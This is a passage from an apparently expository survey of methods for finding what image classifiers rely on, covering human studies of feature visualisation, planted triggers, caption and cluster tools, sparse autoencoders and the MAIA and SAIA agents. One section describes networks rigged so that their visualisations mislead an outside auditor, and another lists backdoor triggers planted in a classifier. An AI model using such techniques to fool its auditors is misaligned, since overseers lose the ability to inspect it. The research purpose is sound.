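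*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that participants can sometimes choose correctly in the game by elimination. If one of the new photographs shows corn, and so do the pictures that excite the unit weakly, a participant can rule that photograph out without knowing what the unit responds to. Replacing the strongly exciting pictures with uninformative ones is a good control, because anyone who still scores above 50% must be using another clue. But elimination cannot fully explain the advantage of photographs over synthesised pictures. When participants saw only one strongly exciting picture and no weak ones, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with a synthesised picture.

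A harder task comes closer to the definition of dependence. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph that activated a unit, each with a square covering a different area. They asked 323 crowd workers which version would activate the unit more. Accuracy was about 67% when workers saw synthesised example images, 66–67% with other kinds of example and 60% with no examples. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible gave 63%. The examples therefore helped only a little, and the synthesised ones had no clear advantage.

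Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the first game to collect over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. People were right about 80% of the time with photographs. In every network, they were right less often with synthesised pictures. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than one from almost a decade earlier.

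They also ran a slightly harder version of the game for two of the networks, in which participants judged photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme photographs in ImageNet. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthesised ones. A description that fits a unit's top nine images may therefore not fit the next thousand, which is a problem for anyone who looks only at exemplars.

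More recent methods produce better pictures. *VITAL* (2025) asked 58 people to judge synthesised images and, in the hardest task, to describe them freely. Its images scored more than 0.2 higher in median similarity than those of competing methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested another new method, MACO, with 174 people and three networks, and found that both the kind of picture and the network affected how well people predicted a unit's response. But it is easier to improve on older synthesised pictures than on photographs. All these experiments are also about units, whereas someone studying a class score at least knows what the model is supposed to recognise.

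### When the picture is misleading

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built networks whose synthesised pictures had nothing to do with their normal behaviour. In one network, they added a small classifier that told photographs from pictures under synthesis with 99.49% accuracy. A unit in this network responded to feathers as usual when the input was a photograph, but during synthesis the added circuit switched it to a different pattern, so the visualisation showed a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use this trick to fool an outside auditor.

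Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary network that nobody had tampered with. They synthesised pictures for each class and compared the activations from these pictures with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a synthesised "cat" were about as similar to those from photographs of unrelated things as to those from photographs of cats. Similarity to the activations from cat photographs rose only in later layers. The synthesised picture may therefore raise the "cat" score by a different path through the network than photographs of cats do.

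Synthesised pictures also have a mathematical limit. Each one approximates the point where a unit's activation is highest, and we can infer little about a function's other values from where it peaks. Suppose two units both reach 10 for a picture of a red tulip, but one gives 9 to anything red and the other gives 9 to any flower. Their synthesised pictures can be identical, even though only the first unit gives 9 to a red car. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, a prediction based on such pictures is not guaranteed to be correct, even if it is only about whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

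They recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a conclusion. That seems right, and it also applies to exemplars, which also come from the extreme end of the activation range.

### How often people find a planted trigger

Predicting a unit's response is only an indirect test of finding faults. Casper and colleagues tested fault-finding more directly by planting 12 triggers, four of each of three kinds, in a network trained on ImageNet.

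| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted in | A smiley face makes the model answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Whole image restyled | Jaguar-fur texture makes it answer "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

They then used nine tools to synthesise or search for features that would cause each wrong answer, without giving the tools any images that contained the trigger. A thousand people took part, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. Participants chose from eight options for each trigger, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

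No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, with a 12.5% chance of being right, 50% correct would mean that (50 − 12.5) / (100 − 12.5), or 43%, had recognised it. None of the tools worked in general for the restyled images. Showing people the output of all nine tools gave the best average, but the lead wasn't statistically significant. The tools failed on different triggers, so using several is still sensible.

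A real inspector would probably do worse, because they wouldn't have eight options that include the right answer. Planted triggers also tend to create unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who didn't know which shortcuts to expect had similar trouble rejecting a faulty model.

### What bounds the search, and how to widen it

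An inspector can notice an attribute only if some of the images on the screen reveal it. If a share p of the images have the attribute, a random sample of n images contains none of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fifth of the horse photographs carry a tag, a random sample of ten will miss it only 11% of the time. If an attribute appears in 1% of images, a sample of 50 will miss it 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of including it takes 299 images. Sorting by score helps if the attribute raises the score, but images with one common cue can fill all the top places. It therefore helps to mix exemplars with errors, random images, images from the middle of the range and photographs from another source. An attribute that appears in none of these has to come from synthesized images or from the inspector's own ideas.

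A person may look at an image with the attribute and still not notice it. Nobody can see the compression traces that affected Stojnić and colleagues' networks, and a slight tint is easy to overlook in a single photograph. Placing two versions side by side, as DeGrave and colleagues did, makes small changes easier to notice. For properties people can't see, a program can measure brightness, sharpness, colour balance and compression in every image and check whether they correlate with the score. DeGrave and colleagues accept that people who describe images in human terms may still miss patterns peculiar to a classifier.

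The inspector's expectations are a subtler problem, because someone who already suspects the flowers is likely to see them in every heatmap. The dermatologists' procedure is a good one to follow. They described the images in random order, before learning the scores, and in free text before using any menu. Adding images from a model without the suspected shortcut also shows how often inspectors report the shortcut when it is absent. Before running the test, the inspector should write down the guess and the result they would expect if it were right.

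Several inspectors help most when they work separately. In the study by Neuhaus and colleagues, the second person checked the first one's 337 findings and removed 15. This reduces false alarms, but a checker who sees only the positive findings cannot add what the first person missed. Two people who each start from scratch can catch both false alarms and missed attributes, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many attributes neither found. If one finds 20 attributes, the other finds 15, and ten are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that all attributes are equally easy to notice. Both people will tend to miss the same obscure attributes, so the true total is probably higher.

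The remaining limit is time. Neuhaus and colleagues' labeller spent about 45 seconds on each class, or 13 hours in total, which left only 4.5 seconds for each direction and its six pictures. DeGrave and colleagues' generators each took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics card. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on all of the roughly 7,000 units in one small network would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. When time is limited, it is usually best to look quickly at everything and then carefully test whatever looks odd. The inspector should also record which images and classes they only glanced at.

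Even a patient inspector can miss a pattern spread over many images. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heatmaps from all 20 classes of their neural network without noticing that it recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make photographs square. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. They discovered this only after a program grouped similar heatmaps. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

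## Collecting candidate attributes from captions, clusters and model features

Researchers noticed the padding on the aeroplane photographs only because a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups. Other programs list candidate attributes, so nobody has to think of "padding" or "flowers" beforehand. The candidates may come from captions of the images, from groups of images that the model gets wrong, or from patterns in the model's activations, and each source limits which attributes can appear on the list.

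### Captions of the model's mistakes

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, introduced a method called Bias-to-Text. It takes the images of one class that a classifier gets wrong, captions them with an existing captioning model and extracts the most common keywords. It then uses CLIP to score each keyword:

keyword score = (average similarity to the misclassified images) − (average similarity to the correctly classified images)

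When the method examined a classifier's mistakes on waterbirds, "bird" scored close to zero because it describes the correctly classified images as well as the misclassified ones. "Bamboo" scored far higher because the classifier often failed on waterbirds photographed on land. In ImageNet, the keyword "flower" came from photographs of ants that CLIP had mistaken for bees. The keywords describe images the model gets wrong, so they can be the opposite of the cue it uses. For the class "blond", the keyword was "man" because the classifier associated blond hair with women.

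A keyword's score had a correlation of −0.95 with the classifier's accuracy on images resembling that keyword. This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because the score and the accuracy are both calculated by comparing the keyword's CLIP similarity to correctly classified images with its similarity to misclassified ones.

The list of candidate attributes depends on the captioning model. Five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one produced "rainforest". The default model missed "boat", which the other four found. Kim, Mo and colleagues warn that captions may be uninformative for medical and satellite images.

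Bias-to-Text needs labelled images, including some that the classifier gets wrong. If a vase classifier depends on flowers and every vase in the test set has flowers, there may be no misclassified images for the method to caption.

### Comparing frequencies with SPELUNKA

SPELUNKA, the tool that found smiling faces over-represented among the top results for "person", needs neither labels nor mistakes. Parent and colleagues designed it for models such as CLIP, which rank images by how well they match a text query. It works as follows:

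1. Caption every image in a collection. Parent and colleagues mainly used BLIP, a small captioning model.

2. Have a language model list the objects and descriptions in each caption, using at most two words for each. These are the *entities*.

3. Merge entities with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television", and drop any that appear fewer than ten times.

4. Rank the images by the examined model's score for the query, and take the top k.

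5. For each entity, subtract its frequency in the whole collection from its frequency in the top k.

6. Resample the images 1,000 times to get a 95% interval for each difference, and keep the entities whose interval excludes zero. Parent and colleagues usually also require a difference of at least five percentage points.

With 400 irrelevant entities, about 20 intervals would exclude zero by chance, although the five-point minimum would remove some of them.

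### What a biased captioner does to the result

Captioning models make mistakes and mention some things more readily than others. Parent and colleagues show that these flaws do not necessarily reverse the direction of a finding.

Let p be the true share of images with flowers in the whole collection, and q the true share in the top k. The captioner mentions flowers in a share α of the images that have them (the true positive rate) and in a share β of the images that don't (the false positive rate). The expected share of captions that mention flowers is then

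whole collection: αp + β(1 − p) = β + (α − β)p

top k: αq + β(1 − q) = β + (α − β)q

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels the β that stands alone:

observed shift = (α − β)(q − p)

The observed shift is therefore the true shift multiplied by the difference between the captioner's true positive rate and false positive rate. Suppose these rates are 0.7 and 0.1, a difference of 0.6, and flowers are in 30% of all images and 50% of the top ones. The true shift is 0.20. Captions mention flowers for 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 28% of all images and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 40% of the top ones, so the observed shift is 0.12, which is 0.6 × 0.20. If we estimate the two rates by checking some captions by hand, we can divide the observed shift by their difference to recover the true shift.

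If the captioner never mentions an attribute, both rates are zero, so the observed shift is zero however large the true shift is. JPEG compression is a likely example, since an ordinary caption would hardly mention it. The observed shift is also zero if the captioner mentions an attribute equally often whether or not it is present. If the captioner mentions an attribute more often when it is absent than when it is present, the observed shift has the opposite sign to the true shift.

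The derivation concerns averages, and a small sample can differ from them. Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed shift is within ε of its expected value, where n is the size of the collection and

ε = √( ½ (1/k + 1/n) ln(4/δ) )

For 2,000 images, a top group of 100 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.15. The expected shift of 0.12 in the flower example is smaller than this, so the theorem does not guarantee that the observed shift has the right sign. That guarantee would require a top group of at least 165 images. The bound is conservative, and resampling will often give a narrower range.

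The formula also assumes that the captioner's two rates are the same in the top images as in the whole collection. Suppose 30% of the images in each group have flowers, but the flowers in the top images are larger, so the captioner mentions them 90% of the time instead of 60%. With a false positive rate of 10%, captions mention flowers for 34% of the top images and 25% of the collection. SPELUNKA would report a shift of 0.09 when the true shift is zero. Checking captions from both groups by hand would reveal the difference in the captioner's rates.

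### How well SPELUNKA works

Parent and colleagues checked 15 associations for "person" in a second collection of faces. Only one changed direction, smiling in one CLIP model, which went from a shift of −0.087 to 0.020. Some nearly vanished, such as "shirt" in another CLIP model, which fell from 0.061 to 0.004. The 15 results are not all independent, because several involve the same model or similar entities, such as "smiling" and "smiling woman".

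In the most direct test, Parent and colleagues planted an attribute by turning a random half of a set of television photographs grey, then ranked the whole set for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 were grey, which would happen less than once in a million times if colour made no difference. SPELUNKA ranked "black-and-white" as the strongest association. Because the grey photographs were chosen at random, the two halves should not have differed systematically in anything else, so the result is good evidence that the ranking depended on colour. Naturally occurring attributes are not assigned at random, so photographs that share one may also differ from the rest in other ways.

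SPELUNKA's best-known figure is an average AUROC of 0.93 across six queries. To get it, Parent and colleagues took the 16 entities with the largest shifts for each query and measured each image's similarity to their names. A second program used these 16 numbers to predict whether the examined model would rank the image in its top 5%. An AUROC of 0.93 means that the program scores a random top image above a random other image 93% of the time, while guessing would give 0.5. A method based on clusters of images averaged 0.79 on the same queries.

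The figure shows that the 16 similarities together predict the ranking well. It doesn't show how many of the associations are correct, or that any one of them affects the score. The similarities come from the same kind of embedding as the ranking, so even irrelevant words might predict it fairly well, much as random strings could support an accurate concept bottleneck model. Repeating the test with 16 random words would show how much the prediction depends on the choice of entities.

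Parent and colleagues suggest pooling the entities from several captioning models. Asking the captioner specifically about lighting, background and image quality would also make sense. Two-word entities still lose most relations between objects. For example, they may include "eagle" and "shoulder" but not show that the eagle is on the shoulder.

### Clusters of mistakes

Another way to find candidates is to group similar images on which the model does badly, then look for what they share. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced a well-known tool for this in *Domino*.

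Domino starts by turning each image into an embedding, the list of numbers that a model such as CLIP uses to compare images with text. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image belongs to one of several groups. Each group has a typical region of embeddings and its own mix of true labels and predictions. The probability that image x belongs to group j is proportional to

P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

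where z is the embedding, y the true label and ŷ the classifier's answer. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on what the images look like. A larger γ puts more weight on separating different kinds of mistake, such as missed vases and bowls mistaken for vases.

To name a group, Domino takes the group's average embedding and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves mostly what is unusual about the group. It then searches a prepared collection of thousands of phrases for the closest match. Domino uses this collection only to name the groups, not to find them.

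To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a model that did badly on a known group. Domino found 36% of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the group's exact name or a synonym in about 35–41% of cases. When the mistakes came from a correlation between the class and something else, as they do with many shortcuts, Domino's mixture model did worse than simply grouping the images by true label and prediction.

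A cluster of mistakes doesn't always mean the model depends on an attribute. The model may have seen too few examples of a rare subject, or learned from wrong labels. *FailureAtlas* (2025) adds that methods of this kind can only use the images in the test set and have difficulty isolating the cause of a failure. Like Bias-to-Text, these methods miss a shortcut that works on every test image. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that Domino could give people a false sense of security.

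### Whether people can use the clusters

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe where an object detector fails. Students wrote each description after seeing 20 images from a cluster made by Domino, a cluster made by the similar tool PlaneSpot, or a random set of mistakes. The researchers then collected other images that fitted the description, and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the class.

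| Source of the 20 images | Images that fit the student's description | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Descriptions fitted significantly more images with either tool than with random mistakes, but only Domino significantly raised the share of correct descriptions. The percentages cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which Johnson and colleagues found enough matching images.

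Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a cluster were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all cluster descriptions. This makes sense because the tools are designed to select mistakes. Suppose a detector finds the train in 90 of 100 snowy photographs, and a cluster consists of the ten failures. The description "snow" would fit every image in the cluster, even though the detector usually finds the train in snow.

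People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the clusters. They gave three different descriptions for 30%.

A newer approach uses a vision-language model to describe each cluster. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 mini a collage of ten images from each cluster and asked for five things the images had in common. From 887 photographs of dogs, the method produced nine clusters, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs on furniture, but it left 53% of the photographs unclustered.

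The classifier was right 90% of the time overall but only 71% of the time on a cluster of 14 photographs described as cluttered, blurred and low in resolution. Accuracy on 14 photographs would be this low by chance about 4% of the time, so it is not very surprising to see it in one of nine clusters.

The method did better when Alblas and colleagues deliberately damaged the photographs by adding blur, rain, snow or black areas. Every damaged image went into one of three clusters, whose descriptions included "noise-overlay" and "vertical occlusion", which fitted the damage fairly well. But motion blur shared a cluster with one kind of black area, and that cluster's description also mentioned "indoor", which did not consistently apply.

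Images of military vehicles were harder. One set came from three videos, and the clusters mostly matched the videos, so the file names would have been just as informative. The classifier was right only 44% of the time on one cluster, which came almost entirely from a low-quality video. GPT-5 mini described the cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and didn't mention the poor quality, which a person would notice immediately.

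*GH-ESD* (2025) replaces the clusters with explanations that a language model generates and a statistical test checks. This makes the method less dependent on how images happen to group together, but again limits it to explanations the language model generates.

### Image patches and their activations

Captions and clusters can describe a model without access to its activations. Methods that use the activations can suggest patterns the model itself distinguishes.

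*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which cuts photographs of one class into segments and runs each segment through the network. It groups segments with similar activations, removes those that fit their group poorly and scores each group with TCAV. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool built around ACE, uses 50 photographs per class by default. It segments each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, and sorts the resulting 7,250 segments into ten groups.

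A segment needs a visible boundary, so this works better for a flower than for a tint that covers the whole picture. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out further problems with ACE. It fills the space around each segment with a fixed colour, which may itself affect the activations, and it allows each segment to belong to only one group.

Their own method, CRAFT, uses rectangular crops instead of segments. It takes them from images that the model *assigned* to the class, including mistakes, since the aim is to explain the model's decisions. It then looks for a small set of concepts that can be added together to reproduce the crops' activations:

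A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each row of A holds the activations for one crop, each column of W is a concept, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. Suppose a layer has three units, and two of the concepts are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (3, 3, 2.5) contains 1.5 of the first concept and 1 of the second. A person who looks at the crops with the most of each concept might name the concepts "petals" and "wood".

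To find out which concepts matter, CRAFT weakens them by random amounts, feeds the altered activations through the rest of the network and records the score:

importance of a concept = (average variance of the score when only that concept changes) / (total variance of the score)

If the score were 3 × petals + 1 × wood, the importances would be 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the multiplier. These importances are stronger evidence than a correlation, although they come from changing activations rather than photographs. When a concept is hard to name, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the process in an earlier layer, which can split the concept into clearer parts.

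Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's answers on new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, people were right 56–66% of the time without explanations and 91–97% of the time with explanations from CRAFT. For a classifier of two kinds of fox, they were right 59–62% of the time without explanations and only 49–57% with CRAFT. No other explanations helped in the fox task either, so a method that helps with one bias may not help with others.

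### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT finds a few concepts for one class. A *sparse autoencoder* learns thousands of features for a whole layer. It turns the layer's activations a into a much longer list z, then reconstructs the activations from that list:

z = φ(E a),  a ≈ D z

Training adjusts E and D, without concept labels, to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most entries of z at zero. The function φ helps produce those zeros. Each entry is a feature, so only a small share of the features are active for any given image.

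*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. On photographs with labelled objects, the resulting features matched the labels better than features from older methods did on almost every measure. On ecological photographs, some features corresponded to parts of animals' bodies, although the method used no labels for those parts. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found interpretable features in several kinds of vision model and used some of them to steer an image generator's output.

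With thousands of candidate features, the main problem is choosing which to examine. One option is to rank features by how well they predict mistakes. *FailSAE* (2026) used sparse features to predict whether CLIP would misclassify an ImageNet photograph, with an AUROC of 0.81. Using CLIP's embeddings without the sparse features gave the worst results of the methods compared. But a feature can predict mistakes simply because it is active in difficult images, and many features a model represents have no effect on a particular class score.

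### Concept circuits

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, also estimated how features affect one another in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and pass information about them through a series of layers. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which learns sparse features that reproduce the calculations in these layers, including the effect of a feature on later layers.

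Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to each later calculation. The connection from feature s to a later feature t is

w(s→t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers in between) · (encoder vector of t)

Two features can have a large w by accident even if they are rarely active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply w by how often the two are active together. The result is a map of connections, or *concept circuit*, that applies to the whole model, not just one image.

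To check the map, they took the ten features with the strongest connections in each class's circuit and replaced each feature's value with its average. Across 50 classes, this lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%. Choosing the ten features by w alone lowered it only to 48%, and replacing random features didn't lower it.

Their search for shortcuts starts from the feature that most affects a class score. They then flag other features that are strongly connected to it but rarely active with it in photographs of the class from three collections. This picked out graffiti for the class "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both shortcuts by inspecting images. The agreement is encouraging, but two known examples don't show how often the method is right.

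The rule's definition of a shortcut is also questionable. Chen and colleagues call features "causal" if they are both strongly connected and often present. If vases stand next to flowers in all three collections, a strong connection from flowers to "vase" would count as causal. A useful but rare cue, such as the plumage of a young bird, could be flagged as a shortcut. Accidental connections are also most likely in pairs that are rarely active together, so a flagged feature needs testing.

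A second experiment provides some evidence that the features can represent a background. Chen and colleagues took a CLIP-based classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, found the features that mattered on only one of the two backgrounds, and replaced their values with their averages. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Replacing the same number of random active features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%. However, the procedure needed training images sorted by background, so someone already had to suspect that the background mattered.

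### How naming can fail

An autoencoder or a concept circuit produces features with numbers instead of names. Chen and colleagues name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, which they accept requires human inspection. Other options are to choose the closest phrase from a collection, as Domino does for clusters, or to give the feature's example images to a vision-language model or an agent.

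All these options can produce a name that is too narrow, too broad or wrong. If every top image for a feature shows tulips in warm light, "tulip" and "warm light" fit equally well. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and CRAFT's explanation included a concept that Fel and colleagues called "ski pants". They reasoned that people often wear such trousers while shovelling snow. That is plausible, but the crops alone cannot show whether the network responds to the trousers, their folds or their colour. A quick check is to collect new images that fit the proposed name and see whether they activate the feature.

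Naming matters most for attributes that people can't see. An autoencoder could in principle learn a feature for JPEG compression if the network represents it, whereas a captioner would probably never mention compression. But someone looking at that feature's top images would see unrelated objects and might discard the feature as meaningless. It is safer to rank features by how much switching them off changes the class score, and to keep the influential ones as candidates even when nobody can name them. Measuring the brightness, sharpness and compression of their top images may then suggest a name.

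## Letting an agent propose and test attributes

Captions, clusters and features produce candidate attributes, but someone still has to test them. An *interpretability agent* is a language model that uses tools to design and run experiments on another model, then reports what it finds. It tests its own candidates and can use the results to propose new ones. With the vase classifier, an agent might see flowers in the highest-scoring photographs, generate images of vases with and without flowers, compare their scores, and try another attribute if the scores hardly differ.

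### From captions to experiments

Earlier programs described a unit in a single pass. MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the images that activate a unit most and uses an image-to-text model to describe what they have in common. It never runs the network on new images, so when attributes always appear together in those images, it can't determine which of them activate the unit.

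In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built an agent that could run experiments, but only with text. It chose inputs for an unknown function, saw the outputs and chose more inputs before describing what the function did. They also made FIND, a collection of functions with known behaviour, to test such agents. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, the agents did better than existing methods but failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately.

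### How MAIA runs an experiment

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, extended this approach to images. Their agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model. The user describes a task, such as explaining what one unit responds to. GPT-4V writes a short Python program, a computer runs it, and the resulting images and scores go back to GPT-4V, which revises its hypotheses and writes the next program. The programs can use these tools:

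| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model query | Returns a unit's activation or a class score for any image |
| Exemplars | Finds the 15 ImageNet validation photographs with the highest values |
| Image generator | Draws a picture from a written description, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Image editor | Changes a picture according to a written instruction, using InstructPix2Pix |
| Describer | Asks a second instance of GPT-4V what one image shows or what several have in common |
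| Log | Saves results for later experiments |

For example, MAIA tested a unit's response to bow ties by generating separate images of a pet and a child wearing them. It can also test combinations that photographs rarely contain, such as a horse with antelope horns.

The second instance of GPT-4V receives neither the hypotheses nor the earlier results. This is meant to reduce confirmation bias. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists similarly described pictures without knowing how the classifier had labelled them. But MAIA chooses when to request such a description, and it tends to do so when earlier hypotheses have failed or the images are complicated.

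MAIA's descriptions were more useful to people than MILAN's. Participants read a description of a unit and chose which of four sets of photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For units in the network ResNet-152, they were right 66% of the time with MILAN's descriptions, 79% with MAIA's and 85% with those of human experts who had used the same tools as MAIA.

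MAIA's advantage over CLIP-Dissect, which picks the best-matching word, is less clear. In an automated test on ResNet-152, images that matched MAIA's labels had an average activation of 3.50, compared with 1.33 for unrelated images, a gap of 2.17. For CLIP-Dissect, the averages were 3.37 and 1.14, a gap of 2.23, so experiments don't always produce a better label than a good word search. MAIA was well ahead on DINO, a vision transformer, where the matching images averaged 1.93 for MAIA and 0.44 for CLIP-Dissect.

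### How MAIA goes wrong

Some of MAIA's errors come from its image tools. The editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and the generator might draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one. Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to request replacements instead, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, but failures still occurred. When DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion, the average activation for matching images rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on a sample of ResNet-152 units, but fell slightly on DINO. The test images also came from DALL-E 3, which may explain part of the gain.

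MAIA could also settle on an answer too soon. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any exemplar had. It then gave the unit an overly specific label based on that picture, without testing a more general one.

The instructions may have encouraged this. They told MAIA to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments. But the best reason to change a hypothesis is usually a low activation where the hypothesis predicted a high one.

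### Finding reliable units in a dog classifier

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to make a classifier less dependent on backgrounds. They trained a network on generated pictures of four dog breeds, with each breed linked to a certain kind of background. The network's accuracy was 0.731 on test pictures with different pairings.

The researchers chose the 50 most informative of the 512 units in the final layer and had MAIA examine each one. MAIA had to label a unit "selective" if the unit responded to a single breed in all surroundings, and "spurious" otherwise. It kept 22 units. The researchers then trained a new final step on those units, using only the original, unbalanced data, and accuracy rose to 0.837.

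| Units used | Number | Training data for the final step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 512 | Unbalanced | 0.731 |
| Most informative units | 50 | Unbalanced | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | Unbalanced | 0.705 |
| Statistical choice | 22 | Unbalanced | 0.757 |
| Choice from MILAN's captions | 23 | Unbalanced | 0.786 |
| Choice from GPT-4V's captions of exemplars | 23 | Unbalanced | 0.690 |
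| MAIA's choice | 22 | Unbalanced | 0.837 |
| Statistical choice | 147 | Balanced | 0.830 |
| Statistical choice | 22 | Balanced | 0.865 |

Just under half of the improvement (0.779 − 0.731 = 0.048) came from reducing the network to 50 units, before MAIA did anything. MAIA's choice of 22 of those units added another 0.058. Using fewer units cannot explain this second gain, because the random and statistical choices of 22 units did worse than all 50.

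Accuracy was 0.690 when GPT-4V only described exemplars and 0.837 when the same model could run experiments as part of MAIA. This suggests that the experiments helped, though MAIA's instructions also contained more information about the task.

Those instructions named the four breeds and all five settings (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow), but not which breed went with which background. MAIA was also told to lean towards "spurious" when unsure. It therefore had to sort units using a known list of backgrounds, which is much easier than discovering that backgrounds matter. Someone with the same list could collect balanced pictures instead, and 320 of them were enough to reach 0.865. The training pictures also came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is closely related to MAIA's own image generator, so MAIA's test pictures probably looked more like the training pictures than like ordinary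 photographs.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to look for biases in the class scores of several ImageNet classes, but they describe the results as broad categories of failure. MAIA found no particular bias for some classes, such as "flagpole", though Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that "absence of evidence (from MAIA) is not evidence of absence".

### SAIA's loop

SAIA, the agent from Li and colleagues, builds on MAIA but focuses on the attributes that affect a class score. Its main addition is a test of its own conclusion. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and works as follows:

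1. *Propose.* The user names the target class and gives SAIA access to the model's score. SAIA can fetch the 15 highest-scoring ImageNet photographs, then writes a list of hypotheses, such as "the model prefers vases with flowers".

2. *Experiment.* SAIA writes code that generates or edits images and records their scores. It analyses the results, updates the list and continues until it has accepted or rejected every hypothesis.

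3. *Conclude.* It describes the dependence in one sentence.

4. *Predict.* A separate instance of a language model reads the conclusion and writes descriptions of twenty new images. All of them should contain the target class. Ten should score high because they have the attribute, and ten should score low because they lack it.

5. *Compare.* An image generator draws the twenty images and the examined model scores them. If the two groups' average scores differ by more than a set threshold, SAIA stops and reports its conclusion.

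6. *Reflect.* Otherwise, SAIA receives the twenty images with their descriptions and scores, together with ten high-scoring photographs. It looks for what the high-scoring images share, whichever group they came from, and returns to step 2 with new hypotheses.

The instructions for step 6 attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", perhaps to make SAIA more likely to criticise it. SAIA is also told to look at cases where similar descriptions led to different scores. The instructions omit MAIA's rule about updating only after higher activations.

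In one published run, SAIA examined a teddy-bear detector and concluded from its first experiments that the detector gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. The next twenty images didn't fit this conclusion well. The highest scores went to images of a child interacting directly with the bear, and an educational setting alone was not enough for a high score. SAIA therefore replaced "educational settings" with "child interaction" as the next idea to test.

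The first conclusion was a reasonable mistake, because pictures of classrooms and nurseries often include children. A system that stopped after step 3 would have reported the setting. One of Li and colleagues' artificial detectors gives its full score only when the person with the teddy bear is young, which would fit the revised idea.

### When the loop stops, and what it costs

SAIA runs for at most ten rounds, each with a set of experiments and a test of the conclusion. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. If no conclusion passes the test within ten rounds, SAIA returns the conclusion that best matched the model's behaviour.

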